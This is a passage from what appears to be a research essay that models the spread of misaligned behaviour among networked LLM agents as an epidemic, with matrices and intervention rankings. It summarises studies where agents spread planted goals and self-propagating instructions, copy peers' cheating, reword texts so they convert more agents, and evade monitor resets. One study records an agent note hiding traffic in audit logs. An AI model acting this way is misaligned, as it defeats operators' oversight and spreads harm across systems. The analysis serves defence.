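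The theory predicted the simulations well. When groups started with 95% of agents on the unfavoured side, the calculated boundary separated the opinion pairs for which they stayed there from those for which they returned to the favoured side. Groups could get stuck on the unfavoured side for more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. A stronger bias prevented this, so Gemma agents always returned to supporting renewable energy over fossil fuels.

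Temporary pressure can permanently change a group's majority view. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to 50 ordinary Gemma agents, then removed them. The ordinary agents kept the new majority view on one contested question about gender, but on renewable energy they returned to their old view even after exposure to 225 fixed agents. In the worked example, about 20 fixed agents would be enough to tip 50 ordinary ones. For some real combinations of model and question, fewer than 10% were enough.

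In this study, "misaligned" means contrary to the opinion that the same group reaches when it starts evenly split. The agents expressed opinions but took no harmful actions. They forgot their own opinions and saw a full list of everyone else's, which probably makes conformity stronger than among agents with separate tasks and memories. The results show that groups of language models can have a tipping point, but not that any particular misaligned behaviour has one.

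### What peer pressure implies for the entries of K

Reinforcement matters only if adoption rises faster than the number of carriers, and the evidence that it does is mixed. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents' responses to disagreeing neighbours resembled a threshold. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, found a gradual rise instead. They asked models whether harmless content was unsafe, then repeated the question with up to six simulated peers giving the wrong answer. The share of correct verdicts that flipped rose by about 12 percentage points with one wrong peer and reached 96% with six.

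Those figures need not mean that the peers reinforced one another. If half of the verdicts would have flipped with no wrong peer, six peers acting independently, each with as strong an effect as the first, would bring the share to about 90%. In a related test, models followed peers towards a verdict of "unsafe" 75% of the time but towards "safe" only 17% of the time, so how often models yield to pressure towards excessive caution is a poor guide to how often they yield to pressure towards harmful action.

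Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, studied groups of agents that answered multiple-choice questions and then revised their answers after seeing their peers' answers. Groups tended to converge on the wrong answer when fewer than about 36 to 39% of agents were right at the start. Increasing the number of agents from 6 to 24 did not help. Hu predicted this tipping point from the behaviour of individual models, without fitting the prediction to the group runs. However, groups started mostly wrong on questions the models found hard, so shared misconceptions as well as pressure from the majority could have kept them wrong.

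Who the peers are can matter as much as how many there are. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models a wrong answer that seven peers had agreed on. On average, the models switched to it 13.3% of the time with peers who had no group label, 16.7% with peers from the model's own group and 7.6% with peers from another group. Even arbitrary labels such as "Group Blue" and "Group Green" had an effect. Having one peer from the majority's group give the correct answer made almost no difference. Reasoning before answering cut conformity to unlabelled peers from 13.3% to 6.7%.

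A single peer can be enough to spread cheating. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) reports a randomised test in which each agent had a peer that stayed silent, encouraged cheating or encouraged honesty. Among DeepSeek agents, 78.3% cheated when the peer was silent, 98.3% when it encouraged cheating and 45.0% when it encouraged honesty. The cheating with a silent peer was mostly spontaneous, so only the 20-point rise when the peer encouraged cheating is evidence of transmission.

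Researchers estimating K should expose agents to one carrier among ordinary non-carriers, because near the carrier-free state an agent that meets a carrier usually also hears from agents that behave properly. A test with one carrier and no honest peers could overestimate the adoption probability, and a test with six or seven carriers in agreement measures adoption at high prevalence. Researchers can then repeat the test with more carriers to measure reinforcement. If adoption follows 1 + αx, α exceeds one only if a carrier is more than 1.5 times as persuasive when half the population are carriers as when almost none are.

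### Copies that accept or refuse together

Even if carriers do not reinforce one another, the agents they contact may respond alike. In the earlier example with ten contacts and an adoption probability of 0.12, a carrier had a 28% chance of converting none of them. If the ten contacts are copies of one model that receive the same message and all respond the same way, the expected number of new carriers does not change, but the carrier has an 88% chance of converting none of them and a 12% chance of converting all ten.

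The effect on spread depends on why the copies agree. If they respond to some detail of the message and every new carrier writes a new message, each carrier separately converts either all the copies it reaches or none of them. R0 is still 1.2, but the chance that a single carrier starts a lasting spread falls from 34% to about 4%.

If the message stays the same, the outcome of the first attempt also determines the later ones. Suppose there is an 8% chance that every copy of a model will adopt a new behaviour on contact, and otherwise every copy is immune. With ten contacts per carrier, the average R0 is 0.8, below the threshold of 1. But out of 100 such behaviours, 92 would convert nobody, while each of the other 8 would multiply tenfold per generation until susceptible agents became scarce. The average is therefore correct for the first generation but misleading after that. Squaring it gives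 an expected 0.64 carriers in the second generation, when the true figure is 0.08 × 100 = 8.

Correlation also makes large tests less informative than their size suggests. If the choices of any two copies have a correlation of r, then n copies give about as much information about the average adoption rate as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.1, a test on 1,000 copies gives about as much information as ten independent trials. Varying the messages and tasks would therefore improve the estimate far more than adding copies.

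Experiments so far give only indirect evidence about the size of this correlation. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, the two Claude models never cheated under any condition, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini agents cheated in nearly every run. Of all agents with a cheating peer, 66.2% cheated, but this average is a poor guide to a population that runs entirely on one of those models. De Marzo and colleagues also found that biases were more alike within a model family than between families.

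Hu and Qu's panels of six different models show that models can agree for several reasons. When the models answered alone, the majority wrongly flagged 21.6% of harmless items, compared with the 8.6% expected if their errors had been independent, because some items were hard for all of them. After six wrong peers had spoken, the majority flagged every item. Hu and Qu could explain this without extra correlation, because the peers' message had made each model so likely to err that independent votes would have given the same result.

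### When invasion by a rare carrier is the right question

A defender of the matrix can reply that this doesn't contradict the threshold theorem. K describes the spread from one carrier in a large population with almost no others, where reinforcement between carriers is irrelevant. With α = 3 and R0 = 0.9, a small enough introduction still dies out. If R0 is above one, the behaviour can invade, and reinforcement affects only how far it spreads.

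This reply is right for a new behaviour that starts in one session of a large population, provided early carriers seldom reach the same agents and agents respond independently. An operator deciding whether to connect two systems that have no carriers can reasonably start with ρ(K). The answer still depends on K staying fixed while the behaviour spreads, and K may change if agents learn from what they see.

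In a small team, one carrier may be enough for the behaviour to take hold. One carrier in a team of six is a prevalence of 17%, far above the 6.1% threshold in the example with R0 = 0.9. An equation for averages is crude for six agents, but one carrier in six is clearly not rare. How visibly active carriers are can also matter more than how many there are. De Marzo and colleagues point out that agents respond to the majority they observe, so a minority that posts more than its share can tip a group without becoming a majority.

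An update can likewise start a population above its tipping point. Without reinforcement, a behaviour that an update gives to many agents at once eventually fades whenever R0 is below one. With reinforcement (α = 3) and R0 = 0.9, the behaviour still fades if the update reaches 5% of agents, but if the update reaches 10%, the behaviour spreads to about 61% and stays there after the operator withdraws the update.

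## When agents learn and change their own transmission rates

In the examples so far, a carrier that appears in December converts as many agents as one that appeared in June. That need not hold if agents learn. An agent may become easier to convert after recording in its memory that a shortcut worked, or harder to convert after recording that a colleague's advice got it into trouble. Wu and colleagues leave this out of their model, which keeps the weights fixed and gives recovered sessions no lasting immunity. Whether the threshold still applies when agents learn depends on what causes the learning and whether it wears off.

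### When the threshold still holds

Let z stand for the agents' dispositions: how easily they adopt a behaviour, how persuasive they are as carriers, how long they remain carriers and whom they contact. The next-generation matrix then depends on z, so it becomes K(z). While carriers are rare, the numbers of carriers, x, and the dispositions change from one generation to the next as follows:

x(n+1) = K(z(n))·x(n)

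z(n+1) = g(z(n), x(n))

The function g describes the learning. Suppose that only carriers cause learning, so that without them dispositions stay at some value z\*, and that dispositions return to z\* after a small disturbance. Linearising both equations around the carrier-free state gives the matrix

[[K(z\*), 0], [C, J]]

C describes how much carriers change dispositions, and J describes how a disturbance in dispositions carries over to the next generation. The zero means a small change in dispositions has no first-order effect on the number of carriers. If 0.1% of agents are carriers and a lesson makes every agent 1% more susceptible, the additional carriers in the next generation amount to about 1% of 0.1%, or 0.001% of the population.

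Because of the zero block, the eigenvalues of the whole matrix are those of K(z\*) and those of J. The eigenvalues of J are all below one in absolute value, since dispositions return to z\*. Carriers can therefore invade only if ρ(K(z\*)) is above one, however strongly they affect the agents around them.

In *Activity-dependent epidemic spreading on multiscale brain networks predicts Alzheimer's disease progression*, Alexandersen, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) derive this result for a harmful protein that spreads between connected parts of the brain. Active neurons pass on more of the protein, which can in turn change their activity. The threshold depends only on the pattern of activity in a healthy brain, not on whether activity changes faster or more slowly than the protein spreads. In simulations with 45 different settings, the measured and calculated thresholds had a correlation of 0.987.

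Learning does affect what happens after the invasion. For one type of agent, let x be the share that are carriers and suppose that

x(n+1) = 1.2(1 + z(n))(1 − x(n))·x(n)

z(n+1) = 0.9z(n) + c·x(n)

Without carriers, z shrinks by a tenth per generation until it reaches zero, so R0 is 1.2 whatever the value of c. The long-run share of carriers depends heavily on c:

| Effect of carriers on other agents | c | Long-run share of carriers |
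|---|---|---|
| They become warier | −0.5 | 2.8% |
| None | 0 | 16.7% |
| They become more receptive | 0.2 | 63.2% |

To predict an invasion, an analyst has to measure K at z\*, which means testing agents in their normal working condition. A fresh copy with an empty memory may be much easier or harder to convert than one with six months of notes. According to *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, giving an agent one simple prior belief can move it anywhere between readily accepting what others tell it and never accepting it.

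### Memory that does not fade

The result above needs dispositions to return to z\*, but a note in a memory file stays there until someone deletes it. If nothing fades, dispositions stay where the last outbreak left them once there are no carriers. The system then has a continuum of carrier-free states instead of one, each with its own matrix K(z) and R0. J has an eigenvalue of one, so a disturbance neither grows nor shrinks.

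The matrix in *Contagion Networks* has ones on its diagonal, which make it unsuitable as a test of the threshold but correctly describe this kind of memory.

The threshold still applies to each introduction separately. If ρ(K(z)) is below one, a small enough group of carriers dies out. But it may leave dispositions slightly changed, and the next group then meets a different K. Suppose R0 starts at 0.80, one carrier starts each outbreak, and every case leaves notes that raise R0 by 0.001. Using the average outbreak size of 1/(1 − R0), and updating R0 only after each outbreak ends, gives:

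| Outbreaks so far | R0 | Expected size of the next outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.857 | 7 |
| 20 | 0.961 | 26 |
| 21 | 0.987 | 76 |
| 22 | above 1 | can grow without limit |

Each outbreak brought the next closer to the threshold, but for most of this history an operator would see only small outbreaks that died out, and might conclude that the system was safe. The last steps toward the threshold are the largest because outbreaks near it have more cases, and each case leaves notes.

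Agents can also change in ways that lower transmission. When Papadopoulos and colleagues paired carriers with agents that had received a warning about self-spreading ideas, the warned agent often talked the carrier out of the idea. One former carrier then added a list of rules to the file it loads at every start, including "Do not blindly execute instructions from this file". If such rules last, each outbreak leaves the population harder to convert, and a system that began above the threshold can end up below it.

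Experiments suggest that agents' memories can be very stable. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, about 100% of 1,473 infected agents kept both the planted goal and the instruction to pass it on, at every interval up to 15 time steps. A loss of 1% per step would have left 86% after 15 steps. These results concern carriers' memories and do not show how long an agent that rejected the goal would remember rejecting it.

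A shared memory can also change agents that never meet a carrier. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) studied agents guided by a biased evaluator. Their records went into a shared store that later agents drew on. The later agents picked up a preference for long answers, and Liu detected this effect when as little as 20% of the material was contaminated. They did not pick up a bias towards authority in any of 15 controlled runs. Whether a disposition lasts therefore depends on the kind of disposition as well as on how the memory works.

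### Drift without carriers

Developers also change agents' dispositions when no carrier is present. Suppose each carrier contacts ten agents and converts 9% of them, so R0 is 0.9. A routine update that makes agents more willing to follow one another's suggestions might raise the conversion rate to 12% and R0 to 1.2. If there are no carriers at the time, the operator will see no change in misbehaviour in the logs. The operator will learn that R0 is now above 1 only by testing the updated agents or when the next carrier appears.

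Agents may also change one another in ways that an analyst would not count as cases. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite experiments by Weckbecker and colleagues in which harmless conversations containing specially chosen tokens shifted other agents' preferences for certain animals. The effect relies on subliminal learning, in which one model's output carries hidden signals of its traits to another model. An agent affected this way might show no misaligned behaviour but be easier to convert later. An analyst who counts only visible carriers would then miss a change in K.

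Training can have the same effect over longer periods if developers fine-tune new models on text that agents wrote. Papadopoulos and colleagues raised this possibility but tested only ideas that spread through contexts and files. Nobody has measured how much either route changes R0 for a misaligned behaviour.

If models keep retraining on data that other models influence, it is not obvious that their dispositions settle at all. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, give a condition under which they do. They consider learners whose predictions change the data on which everyone trains next, as when a credit-scoring model changes how applicants behave. Two numbers describe how one learner affects another:

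- a_ij measures how much a change in learner j's settings disturbs learner i's training.
- μ_i measures how sharply learner i's loss rises as it moves away from its best settings, which makes it resist disturbance.

The ratio Γ_ij = a_ij/μ_i is therefore an upper limit on how far learner i's best settings move when learner j's settings move by one unit. If ρ(Γ) is below one, repeated retraining leads to a single stable outcome from any starting point, and the distance to that outcome shrinks geometrically.

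Suppose a one-unit change in the first learner moves the second by at most 1.5 units, and a one-unit change in the second moves the first by at most 0.4. A change in either learner then returns to it at no more than 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 of its original size, so ρ(Γ) is √0.6, or about 0.77, and retraining settles. If the 0.4 were 0.8, ρ(Γ) would be about 1.10 and the guarantee would no longer apply. Some systems with ρ(Γ) above one may still settle, but Mahrous and Di Pietro constructed worst cases in which no learner that has only local information can avoid losses that keep accumulating for a long time.

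Γ has no terms for carriers, so it does not replace K. It is used to check the earlier assumption that dispositions return to a stable value. An analyst would first check that ρ(Γ) is below one, then find the values where dispositions settle, and then calculate ρ(K) at those values. The theorem also assumes that each learner's loss has a single minimum and curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Large language model training does not meet this condition, so for these models ρ(Γ) is at most a guide.

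### Below the threshold in every generation, but growing

If K changes from one generation to the next, checking the spectral radius each time can give the wrong answer. Suppose workers report to coordinators in odd generations, and coordinators instruct workers in even ones. With coordinators in the first row and column, the two matrices are

A = [[0, 1.5], [0, 0]]

B = [[0, 0], [1.5, 0]]

Under A, each worker carrier converts 1.5 coordinators. Under B, each coordinator carrier converts 1.5 workers. Both matrices have a spectral radius of zero, since if either stayed in force the spread would end within two generations. Alternating them, starting from 100 worker carriers, gives:

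| Generation | Matrix applied | Coordinators | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | A | 150 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 225 |
| 3 | A | 337.5 | 0 |
| 4 | B | 0 | 506.25 |

The number of carriers grows by a factor of 1.5 per generation. The average of the two matrices does not reveal this either, because its spectral radius is only 0.75. The number grows because each matrix applies just when the carriers are of the type that it allows to spread. If the same carriers had started one generation later, when coordinators were giving instructions, they would have converted nobody.

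*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* allows its influence matrix to change in every round. For each round, it tracks the spectral radius of the current matrix and a separate R0, which is the sum of the matrix's entries divided by the number of agents. In this example, the spectral radius would be zero and the R0 would be 0.75. Both would stay below one in every round while the number of carriers kept growing.

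When the order is unknown, the right quantity is the joint spectral radius, which Gian-Carlo Rota and Gilbert Strang introduced in 1960. Among all products of n matrices from the set, one finds the largest norm (a measure of a matrix's size) and takes its nth root, which gives a growth factor per generation. The joint spectral radius is the limit of this factor as n increases. For A and B it is 1.5. Strict alternation gives the fastest growth because using either matrix twice in a row gives zero.

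If the joint spectral radius is below one, carriers die out whatever order the matrices occur in. If it is above one, their number grows under at least one order, though the system may never follow that order. Computing the joint spectral radius is NP-hard even for two matrices, but next-generation matrices have a simple upper bound, which is the ordinary spectral radius of the matrix made from the largest value each entry ever takes. No sequence can grow faster than this bound in the long run, because no entry is negative. In the example, this matrix is [[0, 1.5], [1.5, 0]], and its spectral radius is 1.5.

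When the schedule is known, as it usually is for a daily routine, the analyst can multiply the matrices for one full cycle. Here BA has a spectral radius of 2.25 over two generations, or again 1.5 per generation. The problem is also much smaller if K changes gradually, because the mix of carriers has time to adjust to each new matrix.

### Content that changes as it spreads

What agents pass on can change too. Suppose a behaviour has an R0 of 0.8, but in 1% of transmissions the recipient adopts a variant with an R0 of 1.5. The matrix for the two variants, with the original first, is

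[[0.792, 0], [0.008, 1.5]]

With the variant included, the spectral radius is 1.5, which is above the threshold of 1, but an analyst who has observed only the original would report 0.8.

A carrier of the original leads to an average of about 4.8 carriers of the original, including itself. Each of these produces an average of 0.008 carriers of the variant, or about 0.04 in total. If the number of agents each carrier converts follows a Poisson distribution, as is usually assumed for many independent contacts with a small chance of success, a carrier of the variant starts a lasting spread 58% of the time. About 2.1% of introductions then lead to a large outbreak. If carriers are instead equally likely to stop at any moment, about 1.2% do.

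Even a 2.1% chance matters when introductions are frequent, because a hundred independent ones give an 88% chance of at least one large outbreak. The chance also depends on how far the original is below the threshold:

| R0 of the original | Introductions that lead to a large outbreak |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 2.1% |
| 0.95 | 6.1% |

In *The role of evolution in the emergence of infectious diseases* (2003), Antia and colleagues found that this process can markedly raise the chance that a new disease emerges. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* compares a poorly adapted germ with an R0 of 0.1 and an almost adapted one with an R0 of 0.9. Neither can cause an epidemic as it is, but the average outbreak has 1.1 cases for the first and 10 for the second, so the second has many more chances to mutate.

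Agents change what they pass on much more often than in this example. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, agents that wrote new documents reproduced the instruction to spread the goal 68% of the time and copied it word for word 55% of the time, so they reworded about one in five of the instructions they reproduced. Most rewordings probably lower R0 or leave it about the same, and nobody has measured how many raise it.

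Papadopoulos and colleagues found some evidence of selection in chains of 20 hops. They started with four texts that told agents to carry out an action and pass the text on. Between hops, they wiped everything except the one file loaded at every start. All four texts survived to the last hop. For two of them, nearly all the final copies matched the original, but the other two accumulated changes. Some of the surviving versions converted more new agents than the originals did. One successful change named the agent that had introduced the text, which made it seem more legitimate, and another turned a command into a suggestion. Each version was tested in only 50 meetings, so a measured rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and the best of several versions will look better than it is.

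In other chains, the text kept spreading but its original idea faded. One text first urged agents to take a stand on AI rights. Later agents kept the practice of recording and welcoming the next agent but dropped the stand on rights. Another text first praised American technology and ended as a remark about the kind of computer the agents ran on. Agents had blended these texts with their default instructions and retold them in their own words.

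A text and the idea in it can therefore be on opposite sides of the threshold. Suppose each carrier passes a text to 1.2 agents on average, and the idea survives each hop with probability 0.8. R0 is then 1.2 for the text but 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 for the idea. If 100 agents start with both, after ten generations about 619 carry the text, and about 66 of those still hold the idea. An analyst who counted copies of the text would wrongly expect the harmful idea to take over.

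### Avoiding carriers and evading safeguards

Agents can also change whom they contact. Gross, Dommar D'Lima and Blasius, in *Epidemic dynamics on an adaptive network* (2006), studied a disease in a population where healthy people break off contact with infected ones and link to other healthy people instead. If each link to an infected person breaks at the rate w, then

R0 = (p⟨k⟩/r) × (1 − e^(−w/r))/(w/r)

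Here p is the rate of infection along one link, ⟨k⟩ is the average number of links and r is the rate of recovery. The first factor is R0 without any avoidance. If people break links as fast as the infected recover (w = r), R0 is 37% lower.

This response affects even the first carrier. Contacts avoid the same carrier that prompted their response, so it converts fewer agents over its lifetime. In the coupled equations, the effect of learning on carriers was second-order because a lesson from one carrier changed how agents treated later carriers. K should therefore include responses of this kind from the start, as it would for agents that become suspicious after a carrier's first message and ignore the other nine.

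Avoidance can also help an established epidemic to persist. *Adaptive Dynamical Networks* (2023) explains that healthy people who keep linking to one another accumulate contacts, through which the infection can spread once one of them catches it. In one simulation by Gross and colleagues, p was 0.008, r was 0.002, w was 0.3 and the average person had 20 links. The formula gives an R0 of 0.53, so a new infection would die out. Yet an epidemic that had already spread widely continued, with about 99% of people infected according to their equations.

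Something similar could happen when agents abandon a misbehaving coordinator. If four coordinators each have 25 readers and one becomes a carrier, its readers may move to the other three, which would then have about 33 each. The first carrier does less damage, but the next one can reach a third more agents.

Agents may also learn to evade the safeguard. In the earlier example with 0.5 self-corrections and 1.5 monitor resets per hour, a carrier lasted half an hour on average. If agents learn to avoid half of the resets, the total rate falls to 1.25 per hour and carriers last 0.8 hours. Every entry of K rises by 60%, which would raise an R0 of 0.8 to 1.28. If each carrier learned to avoid resets only after seeing the monitor reset others, the first carriers would still face the full rate. If agents had already learned this during training, or from notes that survived an earlier incident, their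 evasion would affect the invasion threshold from the start.

There is little evidence for this kind of learning. In one run by Papadopoulos and colleagues, an agent wrote in its memory that a rise in traffic was attributed in audit logs to routine maintenance. The note used the science-fiction language common in these runs, so it may have been role-play rather than working concealment. In another test, the researchers evolved texts over 15 generations to get past the warning about self-spreading ideas. None of the more than 150 texts they tried spread beyond one hop.

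### How human epidemics differ

People also change their behaviour during epidemics. According to *A scoping review of COVID-19 modelling studies in Belgium 2020-2024*, people in the United States and Britain reduced their contacts as cases rose in the 1918 influenza pandemic, and many did so again during COVID-19. Breban and Vardavas (2026), in *Modeling the impact of human behavior on infectious disease epidemiology*, write that epidemiologists treated behaviour as fixed for most of the twentieth century, and that COVID-19 exposed the limits of this approach. Funk, Bansal and colleagues (2014), in *Nine challenges in incorporating the dynamics of behaviour in infectious diseases models*, had noted that parameters usually held constant can change in response to the disease.

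Lasting immunity, avoidance of the sick and the evolution of new variants occur among both people and AI agents. The main difference is their speed, which matters relative to the length of a generation. If agents learned a thousand times faster than people but also passed a behaviour on a thousand times faster, the equations would be the same apart from the unit of time. The difficulty arises when agents learn within a single generation, for instance by writing a new rule into memory in the same turn that they read a carrier's message.

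The spread of behaviour among agents also differs from the spread of disease in ways other than speed. One update can change the susceptibility of every copy of a model at once, whereas even a mass vaccination campaign changes people's susceptibility one person at a time. An agent that rewrites a message can try to make it more convincing, but a virus's mutations aren't aimed at any effect. A message between agents can also both transmit the behaviour and change how the recipient treats later messages, while a germ doesn't carry opinions about the disease. In the experiments where warned agents talked carriers out of an idea, the same conversation could have spread either the idea or resistance to it.

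Agents are easier to model than people in one respect, because an operator can restore an agent to an earlier saved state. If agents start every task from the same saved state and no outside memory carries over between tasks, their dispositions return to z\* by design, and the original threshold applies until the next update.

### Repairing the matrix

Where memory does survive, an analyst can sometimes treat different dispositions as different types of agent. Suppose each carrier contacts ten agents at random. Ordinary agents adopt the behaviour with probability 0.05, and agents with a past incident in their notes do so with probability 0.30. If both kinds are equally persuasive as carriers and s is the share with such notes, then

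R0 = 10 × [0.05(1 − s) + 0.30s] = 0.5 + 2.5s

R0 is 0.75 when 10% of agents have such notes, and it reaches one at 20%. The operator can easily count the agents with these notes and track their share long before any outbreak becomes large. This works when a few recognisable dispositions account for most of the variation, but not for a variant of the behaviour that nobody has seen, because there is no data to fill in its row and column of the matrix.

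If dispositions change much more slowly than carriers reproduce, the analyst can instead treat z as constant during each outbreak and recalculate ρ(K(z)) between outbreaks. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 carriers and an R0 of 0.9. If R0 rises by 0.001 per generation, it takes 100 generations to reach one, and by then the expected number of carriers has fallen to 0.5. The outbreak is almost certainly over before the change matters. If R0 rises by 0.02 per generation, it reaches one after five generations, when about 73 carriers are left, and their number can then start to grow.

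Monthly model updates are slow in this sense if agents exchange messages every few minutes. If dispositions instead adjust almost completely within a generation, the analyst can replace z with its value for the current share of carriers. Learning then becomes a fixed non-linear response, like the reinforcement between carriers described earlier. Memory files often fall between these cases because agents update them about as often as they pass behaviours on, so the analyst has to simulate carriers and dispositions together.

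The most direct solution is to keep measuring K on agents taken from the running system with their memories intact. This suits gradual drift and planned updates, which operators can test before release. But each measurement has to be faster than the change. If R0 rises by 0.05 a week and an estimate takes four weeks, a system measured at 0.9 may have reached 1.1 by the time the estimate is ready.

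Re-estimation also takes a lot of data. In the first example of R0, a rise in the adoption probability from 8% to 12% took the system over the threshold. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 880 independent exposures for each of the old and new versions. Because copies of one model may respond alike, the exposures would have to cover many messages and tasks. They would also have to include variants of the behaviour from recent logs, because a test that always uses the original text cannot detect a variant that spreads better.

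## Using the matrix to choose interventions

Estimates of K for AI agents are rough and can go out of date within weeks, but an operator can often compare two interventions without a precise estimate. For example, halving every adoption probability would halve ρ(K), even if the operator doesn't know how many contacts carriers make and so can't calculate ρ(K) itself.

### Which factor each measure changes

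| Measure | Factor it changes | Part of K that falls |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a link or limiting its traffic | Exposure rate | One entry |
| Verifying facts in advance | Share of agents that are susceptible | Row of the agents that verify |
| Warning agents or training them to resist | Adoption probability | Row of the agents that become harder to convert |
| Correcting or resetting carriers sooner | Time spent as a carrier | Column of those carriers |
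| Deleting shared files sooner | Time for which a file can convert readers | Column of the files |

Cutting a type's row by some percentage has the same effect on ρ(K) as cutting its column by the same percentage, because an agent continues the spread only if it is converted and then converts others. Niu and colleagues note that an operator can therefore choose different measures for different agents, but they leave open how best to divide a limited verification budget.

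The effects of measures that change different factors multiply. Lowering adoption by 20% and the time spent as a carrier by 25% reduces each entry to 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of its original value. Doubling the rate of one way that agents stop being carriers can lower K by less than half. In the earlier example, with 0.5 self-corrections and 1.5 monitor resets an hour, doubling the resets lowers K by 43% because the self-correction rate stays the same.

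For shared files, the threshold can be expressed as the length of time a file stays readable. In the earlier invented example for OpenAI's message board, participation sustains itself if posts stay readable for more than about 13 hours. If that time were cut from five days to one, each agent would still bring in 1.8 others.

Some measures remove carriers without changing K. If R0 is 1.2 and an operator resets 90% of carriers once, the number of carriers recovers in about 13 generations. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that once an idea has infected much of a network, operators would have to reset most infected agents at once to stop it from spreading back to the rest.

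### How many agents to protect

Suppose all agents are alike and a share f of them cannot adopt the behaviour. Each carrier then converts (1 − f)R0 others, which is below one when

f > 1 − 1/R0

This immunised fraction is 17% for an R0 of 1.2, 50% for an R0 of 2 and 75% for an R0 of 4. If the protection works in only 80% of the agents that receive it, the operator has to give it to 1.25 times as many.

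The formula still works in a mixed population if the same share of every type is immune, because every entry of K then falls by the same percentage. It fails if the operator protects some types more than others. In the earlier example of coordinators and workers, R0 was 1.2 and one agent in twenty was a coordinator. With 1,000 agents, the numbers needed to reach the threshold are:

| Who receives protection | Agents protected |
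|---|---|
| The same share of each type | 167 |
| Workers only | 295 |
| Coordinators only | 19 |

The last two figures come from the type reproduction number, T, which Roberts and Heesterbeek introduced in 2003. T is the expected number of carriers of a given type that one carrier of that type produces, directly or through chains of other types. A coordinator converts 0.6 coordinators directly. It also converts 1.5 workers, who convert other workers, bringing the total to 5. Each of these 5 converts 0.2 coordinators, which adds 1 coordinator. T for coordinators is therefore 1.6, and the operator has to protect 1 − 1/1.6 = 37.5% of them. For workers, T is 1.45 and the share is 31%.

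Protecting a small share of a large group can involve more agents than protecting a large share of a small one, so *Individual and neighborhood based socioeconomic factors relevant for contact behaviour* multiplies each share by the group's share of the population before comparing strategies. For agents, the operator should also consider the side effects of protection, since slowing down 19 coordinators might delay the whole system.

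Protecting one type of agent is not always enough to stop the spread. If each worker converted 1.1 other workers, the behaviour would keep spreading even if no coordinator could adopt it.

R0 can also understate the effort needed to stop the spread. *Understanding the Role of Environmental Transmission on COVID-19 Herd Immunity* warns of this for infections with more than one type of host. In the message-board example where each agent brings in 1.25 others through its posts, ρ(K) is about 1.12. The 11% cut this implies is enough only if the operator applies it to both the number of posts per agent and the number of agents that each post brings in. If the operator cuts only one of them, the cut must be 20%.

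### Which link to cut

*Extending the type reproduction number to infectious disease control* (Shuai, Heesterbeek and van den Driessche, 2012) applies the same idea to single entries of K and calls the result the target reproduction number, T. Dividing the chosen entry by T brings ρ(K) to one, so the required cut is again a fraction 1 − 1/T of the entry.

In the example of networked and tool agents, ρ(K) was 1.092. Changing one entry at a time gives:

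| Conversions | Entry of K | T | Cut needed to reach the threshold | ρ(K) after halving the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networked agents by networked agents | 0.75 | 1.25 | 20% | 0.883 |
| Networked agents by tool agents | 0.55 | 1.60 | 37.5% | 0.964 |
| Tool agents by networked agents | 0.40 | 1.60 | 37.5% | 0.964 |
| Tool agents by tool agents | 0.45 | 3.75 | 73% | 1.025 |

To derive the 1.25, first suppose that networked agents cannot convert each other. One networked carrier then leads, through tool agents, to an average of 0.4 further networked carriers, each of which leads to 0.4 more, and so on. The expected total, including the original, is 1/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67 carriers. If each of them then converts 0.75 networked agents directly, there are 1.25 direct conversions.

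Shuai and colleagues prove that when R0 is above one, a measure that targets only some entries must always cut them by a larger proportion than a measure that targets all of them. Here, an 8.5% cut to all four entries is enough to bring R0 down to one. Removing one entry completely would still fail if the remaining entries could sustain the spread on their own.

The two links between types have the same target number. Shuai and colleagues make the same point about cholera, where keeping human waste out of the water and keeping people from drinking contaminated water require equal cuts. Likewise, an operator can either stop carriers from writing to a shared file or stop other agents from reading it.

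Equal effects on the threshold do not mean equal numbers of cases. If the operator halves one of the two links, the expected total number of carriers from one starting carrier is:

| Link halved | Starting with a networked agent | Starting with a tool agent |
|---|---|---|
| From tool to networked agents | 34.5 | 19.1 |
| From networked to tool agents | 27.3 | 29.1 |

It is better to halve the link that leads out of the type where incidents usually start.

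The same calculation applies to Bos and Bosi's loop between people and an AI system. They derive the minimum filtering of the AI's output that keeps the loop stable. In the earlier example with their equations, people's errors level off at about 1.5 times the AI's error if the AI does not retrain. A filter that removed about a third of the AI's error before it reached people would lower that ratio to one, and errors would no longer grow when the AI retrained on social content.

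### Ranking entries with the leading eigenvectors

With many types, it is quicker to rank all the entries at once. Let v be the leading eigenvector of K, which gives the mix of carriers in each new generation. Let u be the leading eigenvector of K with its rows and columns swapped. It shows how much one carrier of each type contributes to later spread. For a small change, lowering K_ij by 1% lowers ρ(K) by

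K_ij u_i v_j / (ρ(K) Σ_k u_k v_k) percent

An entry therefore matters more if it is large, if many carriers belong to the sending type and if the agents they convert spread the behaviour widely. In the example, v is 62% networked and 38% tool agents, and a tool carrier contributes 0.86 times as much to later spread as a networked one. Lowering an entry by 1% lowers ρ(K) by 0.45% for conversions among networked agents, 0.20% for each of the two links between the types and 0.14% for conversions among tool agents. Apart from rounding, these effects always add up to 1%, because lowering every entry by 1% lowers ρ(K) by 1%.

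The ranking agrees with the target reproduction numbers, but the formula is accurate only for small changes. It predicts that cutting conversions among tool agents by 59% would reach the threshold, but the cut needed is actually 73%.

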